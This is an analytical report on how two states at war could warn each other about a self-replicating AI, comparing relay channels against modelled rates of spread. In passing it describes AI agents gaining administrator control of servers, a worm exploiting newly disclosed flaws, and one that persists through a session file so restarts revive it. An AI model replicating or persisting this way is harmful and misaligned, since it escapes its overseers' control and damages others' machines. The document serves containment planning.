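Norway had no permanent technical liaison in 1995, when its scientists launched a research rocket that Russian radar picked up. They had told the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. A warning about an AI could get lost in the same way between the receiving state's foreign ministry and the people who run its networks, so the liaison should write to both.

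These cases provide limited evidence of how quickly the centres work. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how long the centres take to translate and pass on messages, but give no times themselves. The centres also have little practice with cyber incidents. They have carried cyber notifications since 2013, but according to figures from the American centre's director, there were only 26 between 2017 and 2022, some of them to or from countries other than Russia. By comparison, the New START arms treaty produced 2,073 notifications in 2022 alone.

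A larger network exists for investigating cybercrime. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each of its about 80 members to name a contact point that has trained staff and is available at all hours. The contacts are mostly police officers and prosecutors. Often their most urgent job is to have a company preserve data for at least 60 days, so that it isn't deleted before the formal request arrives. This would help A and B save evidence, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to switch off a copy of the AI. Ukraine is a member, but Russia never joined. A newer UN convention, which Russia promoted, provides for a similar network that might include both sides in more conflicts.

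National computer emergency teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, do work closer to what A and B would need. They routinely exchange fingerprints and addresses linked to malicious software. In 2013 the United States and Russia arranged for their teams to share this information directly.

### The Conficker Working Group

Volunteers coordinated a technical defence against the Conficker worm across borders without a treaty. The worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Every day, each copy generated a list of 250 web addresses to check for new instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, which let them register the addresses before its creators did.

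In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses, including China's national registry, announced that they were working together against the Conficker worm. About three weeks later a new version appeared that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from April 1, spread over more than 100 national and other top-level domains. The group had less than four weeks to persuade registries around the world to block them, and it largely succeeded.

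April 1 passed quietly. A week later, the worm's creators sent an update directly from one infected machine to another, which blocking addresses couldn't prevent. Millions of computers remained infected because the group had no power over their owners. Experts from rival countries organised this response in under a month, which is encouraging but far too slow for the faster rates in the growth model. The group had to find many of its contacts during the emergency, whereas permanent liaisons would already have them.

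### What survived the war in Ukraine

Routine contact between the American and Russian centres continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that operators kept sending test messages several times a day. The United States kept sending New START notifications until June 2023, four months after Russia suspended the treaty. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024) reports that the American centre was still operating around the clock in December 2024.

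Contacts between senior officers fared worse. The Washington Examiner's *US and Russia agree to restart military communications* reports that the United States and Russia suspended high-level military contacts in autumn 2021 and agreed to resume them only in February 2026. The New START treaty expired on the day of that agreement, and NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, notes that the treaty's information-sharing ended too. The desks therefore have less information to exchange now.

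The computer emergency teams also lost some of their contacts in March 2022, when their international association, FIRST, suspended its members from Russia and Belarus. FIRST can choose its members, whereas the nuclear centres operate under an agreement between two governments that both still want it.

This is only limited reassurance for A and B, because the United States and Russia were not fighting each other. The grain centre in Istanbul, which did involve states at war with each other, is better evidence, and it lasted a year.

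### Speed against secrecy

If A withholds details to protect its intelligence sources, B can lose a lot of time. Suppose B's engineers can check 100 machines an hour. If A sends only a general description that fits 5,000 machines, the search takes 50 hours, but adding detailed logs that narrow the list to 300 cuts it to three hours.

A could decide in peacetime which details its engineers may release immediately. Fingerprints, the time of the first copy and a description of the break-in would probably be safe to release. A's intelligence service might want to approve anything that shows how A found copies inside B. The weights should never go through the channel, because B might keep a powerful AI and use it in the war.

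The neutral engineers would let A share less with B. A could show them its full logs in its own room, and they could then send B a separate message confirming that the logs show an AI copying itself. B would get an independent opinion within the hour without seeing A's secrets. Both sides would have to trust the engineers, though, and the CIA's hidden ownership of a Swiss encryption company gives them some reason not to. Letting each side reject individual engineers would help a little.

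Experience in Syria supports keeping the exchanges narrow. Weiss and Ng argue that avoiding collisions was possible because it required relatively little trust. Plans for joint attacks on terrorist groups, which would have required both sides to share sensitive intelligence, were never carried out. Triolo likewise thinks an AI incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

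### Skill, expulsion and authority

The officers on the Syria line had calls every day, but an AI liaison might wait years for a real warning. Engineers with nothing to do lose their skills, and the good ones leave. Regular drills would help, especially with planted errors. The organisers could send an old log with one wrong character in a fingerprint, or the fingerprint of a public model, and time how long the shift takes to get correct instructions to B. The engineers could also handle warnings about ordinary malicious software. Because AI changes quickly, they would need to spend part of each year in a laboratory that works with current systems.

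War could remove the liaisons just when A and B need them. Either government might recall its team, and the host might expel people it suspects of spying. This is the main reason to have the neutral state employ the core staff. They should also work in the neutral state's capital, out of reach of the kind of fighting that closed the Swiss embassy in Tehran.

Neutral engineers have no authority to give orders in B, and B's own liaisons might have little more. For a military line between the United States and Iran, Crisis Group recommended officers ranked colonel or higher, with direct access to senior commanders and decision-makers at home. It also suggested several layers of contacts so that an intermediary could quickly work up the chain of command in a crisis. Liaisons for AI incidents don't need that rank if they have the phone number of the official with pre-delegated authority and are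 allowed to call it at any hour.

Sometimes that official will refuse or turn out not to control the machines. An early refusal still helps A, which can then start cutting its links to B while there are few copies on its own side.

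## Four ways of warning, timed against three rates of spread

The number of copies running by then depends on the total time the stages took. The table adds up the hours for four ways of warning B, starting when A's engineers recognise that an AI is copying itself. A doesn't wait to find out who built it.

| Hours | Decide to warn | Relay | Verify and decide | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
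| Improvised relay | 12 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 44 |
| Standing procedure | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| Procedure with liaisons | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 11.5 |
| Liaisons and pre-delegated authority | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

These totals are an illustration. A few of the hours rest on real cases, but most are guesses.

The twelve hours allowed for deciding to warn is a guess, and probably an optimistic one, since OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. An agreed trigger could cut the decision to an hour, as in the earlier example. Four hours leaves time for a minister who wants to see the evidence before admitting anything to an enemy. With pre-delegated authority, a duty officer only has to fill in and sign the form.

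The relay has the best evidence behind it. Baek reports that in January 2020 President Trump had Iran's message five minutes after the Swiss received it, but the American message to Iran had to be taken by hand to a ministry at night. Four hours seems a fair estimate for that kind of delivery, though it may be too short when the embassy has closed, as the Swiss embassy did in March 2026. The one-hour estimate for a terminal in B's duty office allows a few minutes for the message to arrive and the rest for translation and an acknowledgement. Having engineers and a translator on shift might halve that.

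Verification time is the weakest estimate, because no government is known to have checked such a claim from an enemy. Services Australia took five and a half days to act on a warning from a company it had no reason to distrust, while OpenAI took five and a half hours to act on an alert from its own systems. The 24-hour estimate lies between the two. An improvised warning may also give B little to check. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) shows how much two accounts of the same attack can differ in detail. The eight, three and one hours in the other rows are guesses. The one-hour figure is slightly optimistic, since the practised shift in the invented timeline took 1 hour 50 minutes to get from A's message to B's first match.

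The four hours allowed for acting are for isolating the machines that B knows about. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face needed two days to end the July attack after detecting it, but Hugging Face had no warning that described the attacker. If B also needed two days, the totals would range from 50 to 88 hours, and the choice of channel would matter much less. The last row allows only one hour, on the assumption that operators have agreed beforehand to obey the official's order.

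### How many copies by then

The next table applies the growth formula to these totals, with one starting copy and no limit on the number of machines.

| Copies when B acts | 6% of attempts succeed (doubling in 10 hours) | One in three succeeds (2 hours) | Every attempt succeeds (50 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised relay, 44 hours | 22 | 4 million | More than there are machines |
| Standing procedure, 17 hours | 3 | 354 | 1.4 million |
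| Procedure with liaisons, 11.5 hours | 2 | 53 | 14,000 |
| Liaisons and pre-delegated authority, 3 hours | 1 | 3 | 12 |

The formula gives about 8 quadrillion copies for the top right cell, nearly a million for every person on Earth. Even 4 million copies would need at least a fifth of the data-centre GPUs that Guan and colleagues estimate Nvidia shipped in four years.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* may give a more realistic ceiling. The security researchers spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers that run Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own hardware, and accept connections from anyone. They found 175,108 in 130 countries, but about 23,000 of these produced most of the activity. The true ceiling could be lower, because many of these machines run only small models and an AI might not be able to take over every open server. It could also be higher, because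 some GPU servers don't run Ollama.

If the AI can use at most 23,000 machines, the 4 million copies become about 22,900, the 1.4 million become 22,600, and the 14,000 become about 8,800. The smaller figures hardly change. The huge numbers in the table therefore all mean that the AI has filled nearly every machine it can use. After that, a warning that arrives a few hours sooner or later makes little difference.

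At the two-hour doubling time, the standing procedure helps most. It saves 27 hours, compared with 5.5 for liaisons and 8.5 for pre-delegated authority, and reduces the number of copies from the ceiling to a few hundred. Pre-delegated authority might be the better second step. If the savings add up, it would shorten the standing procedure to 8.5 hours and leave about 19 copies, whereas adding liaisons instead leaves 53. Pre-delegated authority also doesn't require a staff of 15, although the official would have to judge the evidence without their help.

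If every attempt succeeds, only the three-hour chain allows action while there are still few copies. At the ten-hour doubling time, even a warning sent through an improvised relay arrives in time if A noticed the first copy.

The same calculation works for other rates of spread. If defenders can cope with 1,000 copies, the AI can double about ten times before there are too many, so a warning chain is fast enough if its total time is less than ten doubling times. The improvised relay is fast enough only if the doubling time is above 4.4 hours, the standing procedure above 1.7 hours, liaisons above about 70 minutes, and pre-delegated authority above 18 minutes.

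The reassuring result for slow spread is uncertain, though, because the true rate behind the 6% could be as high as 17%. At 17%, the improvised relay would leave about 4,000 copies instead of 22, while the standing procedure would leave 25. A government that has measured only a handful of hops can't safely assume it has two days.

### When nobody notices for a day

All these figures assume that A notices the AI immediately, when there is only one copy. If it instead spreads unnoticed for 24 hours, with one attempt in three succeeding, there are about 4,000 copies before A starts to decide anything. With liaisons and pre-delegated authority, B still acts only three hours later, but by then there are about 11,000 copies. If A had noticed at once, the standing procedure alone would have left 354.

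The best channel is 41 hours faster than the improvised one, so detecting the AI 41 hours late cancels the gain. OpenAI's delay in catching its own agents was much longer than that. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

But a flat 24 hours is arbitrary, because people notice a fast-spreading AI sooner. The earlier estimate, for a median dwell time of 14 days, put the first notice at 46, 14 and 7 hours for the three rates. The table below adds those delays, again without a ceiling.

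| Copies when B acts | Doubling in 10 hours, unnoticed for 46 | Doubling in 2 hours, unnoticed for 14 | Doubling in 50 minutes, unnoticed for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised relay | 530 | More than there are machines | More than there are machines |
| Standing procedure | 80 | 41,000 | More than there are machines |
| Procedure with liaisons | 55 | 6,200 | 4 million |
| Liaisons and pre-delegated authority | 30 | 330 | 3,400 |

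If defenders can contain up to 1,000 copies, every channel is still fast enough at the slowest rate, only pre-delegated authority is fast enough at the middle rate, and no channel is fast enough at the fastest. This change affects the standing procedure most, because it is no longer fast enough when the AI doubles every two hours.

If the AI goes undetected for 122 days, the median for spies in Mandiant's figures, the improvised relay fails even at the slowest rate, with about 4,500 copies. The standing procedure would leave about 675. At the two faster rates, there are already more than 1,000 copies when the first owner notices, so any warning would be too late.

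For A and B, a cheap way of spotting copies sooner could therefore help more than a better channel. Companies could, for example, compare reports of unexplained transfers of large files. Each improvement also makes the other more useful, because noticing an AI on its first day helps little if the warning then takes two more days.

### How far to trust these sums

The formula assumes a constant rate of growth, but real growth could come in jumps. Willison notes that OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. A self-replicating AI with that kind of access could install many copies at once if the machines had suitable GPUs. A jump from one copy to 41 would equal 11 hours of growth at the two-hour doubling time.

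A newly published flaw could have a similar effect. Guan and colleagues gave their worm public documents about flaws disclosed after its language model was trained. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines with those flaws. SentinelLABS found that 48% of the Ollama hosts used the same format for compressing models, so one flaw in handling that format could expose a large share of them on the same day. The success rate in the formula would then rise sharply while A and B were still exchanging messages.

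The AI could also spread much more slowly. At the Toronto worm's early pace of about three machines a day, there would be six or seven copies by the time a warning arrived through an improvised relay, 44 hours later. That is a third of the number in the table's column for the slowest spread.

The formula also treats every copy as equally capable, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the Palisade tests, later copies of Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of their targets in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64% for the original. But a smaller share of their runs than the original's produced a working copy. The targets differed, so the copies may not have become better attackers. Air and colleagues attribute the failed installations mostly to transfers timing out and the AI running out of working memory, and better software might fix both.

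Later copies can also learn from earlier ones. The Toronto worm's copies shared the passwords they found, so one copy could log in with a password that another had just stolen. The worm also rewrote its own code several times after a failure. Copies like these could become better at spreading during an outbreak.

The table is too pessimistic because it assumes that A does nothing at home while it waits. Suppose that half of the successful attempts land on A's machines and that A removes those copies immediately. The effective success rate then drops from one in three to one in six, and after 44 hours there would be about 3,400 copies instead of 4 million. A is unlikely to catch every copy that quickly, but the example shows how much it can gain without B's help. Meanwhile, A could use what it learns from the copies it removes to improve its warning.

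### A shutdown that misses some copies

The most doubtful assumption is that the number of copies drops to zero once B acts. If defenders have a 90% chance of catching each copy, independently of the others, the chance of catching all *n* copies is 0.9ⁿ. That is 73% for three copies, 10% for 22 and less than half a percent for 53. Even at 99% per copy, the chance is 59% for 53 copies and only 3% for 354. A defender who acts after three hours might therefore catch every copy in one sweep, while one who acts after 17 hours almost certainly won't.

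The copies B misses soon replace the ones it removes. If B removes 90% of 354 copies, about 35 remain, and at a two-hour doubling time they are back to 354 in less than seven hours. Guan and colleagues point out that surviving copies of their worm could also reinfect cleaned machines unless someone had closed the way in.

Restarting a machine may not help either. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between AI agents as written instructions, without copying model weights. It adds itself to a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, so restarting the agent also restarts the worm. A self-replicating AI could presumably leave itself similar instructions.

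Some machines would also be out of B's reach. Cloud companies can disable a customer's machine, but nobody has that power over a computer in someone's home. B's police could visit a few dozen homes in a day, but not thousands. When SentinelLABS sorted the Ollama hosts by network type, 56% were on consumer internet providers or other fixed-line networks. It could not classify another 19%.

B should therefore plan for repeated sweeps and keep the channel open between sweeps. If A finds a new variant during the second sweep, B needs to hear about it as quickly as it heard the first warning. Over several days, the liaisons could save much more than the 5.5 hours in the table, because they would also speed up every later question and answer.

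### When speed doesn't decide the outcome

A fast message achieves little if B won't act on it. B's leaders may refuse to act to show defiance. An official said that Iran cut off direct contact with Washington in April 2026 to express "dissatisfaction and resistance", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by IranWire. B's leaders may also leave the copies running because they think the AI hurts A more than it hurts them.

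Copies in other countries are a similar problem. According to The Decoder, Palisade thinks an AI that crosses borders would be a jurisdictional nightmare for anyone trying to shut it down. If A and B clear all their machines within three hours but another state does nothing, the AI can return to both. If A agrees, the intermediary could warn other governments at the same time. Unlike A and B, it probably has diplomatic relations with most of them.

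The table also leaves out any effect of a warning other than containment. Even if A's warning arrives after the copies have filled every available machine, it may still persuade B not to retaliate against A.

This is a good reason to keep even a slow channel. A denial reaches B's leaders after only the first two stages, which take 16 hours by improvised relay and an hour with liaisons and pre-delegated authority. It also needs little proof, as long as it makes B hesitate. In the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread around the world. They still wanted China's help, which a mistaken retaliation would have ruled out.

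How quickly a message must arrive depends on B's plans. Iran waited five days after the killing of Soleimani before it retaliated, so a message that took two days could still have influenced the decision. The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike* reports that Iran's foreign minister answered the first American message angrily and that later exchanges were more measured. A second denial may likewise work after a first one fails, but only if the channel stays open.

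A former Swiss ambassador argued in Fortune during the 2026 war that someone must always be able to speak to both sides, and that such channels have repeatedly prevented escalation. He has an interest in saying so, and he admits that he can only assume what the messages of 2020 contained. Those messages also passed between countries that were not yet at war. A and B are already attacking each other, so B has forces ready to strike and could retaliate within hours. A denial that arrives after 16 hours might come too late to stop B's first retaliatory attack, though it could still give B a reason not to order another.
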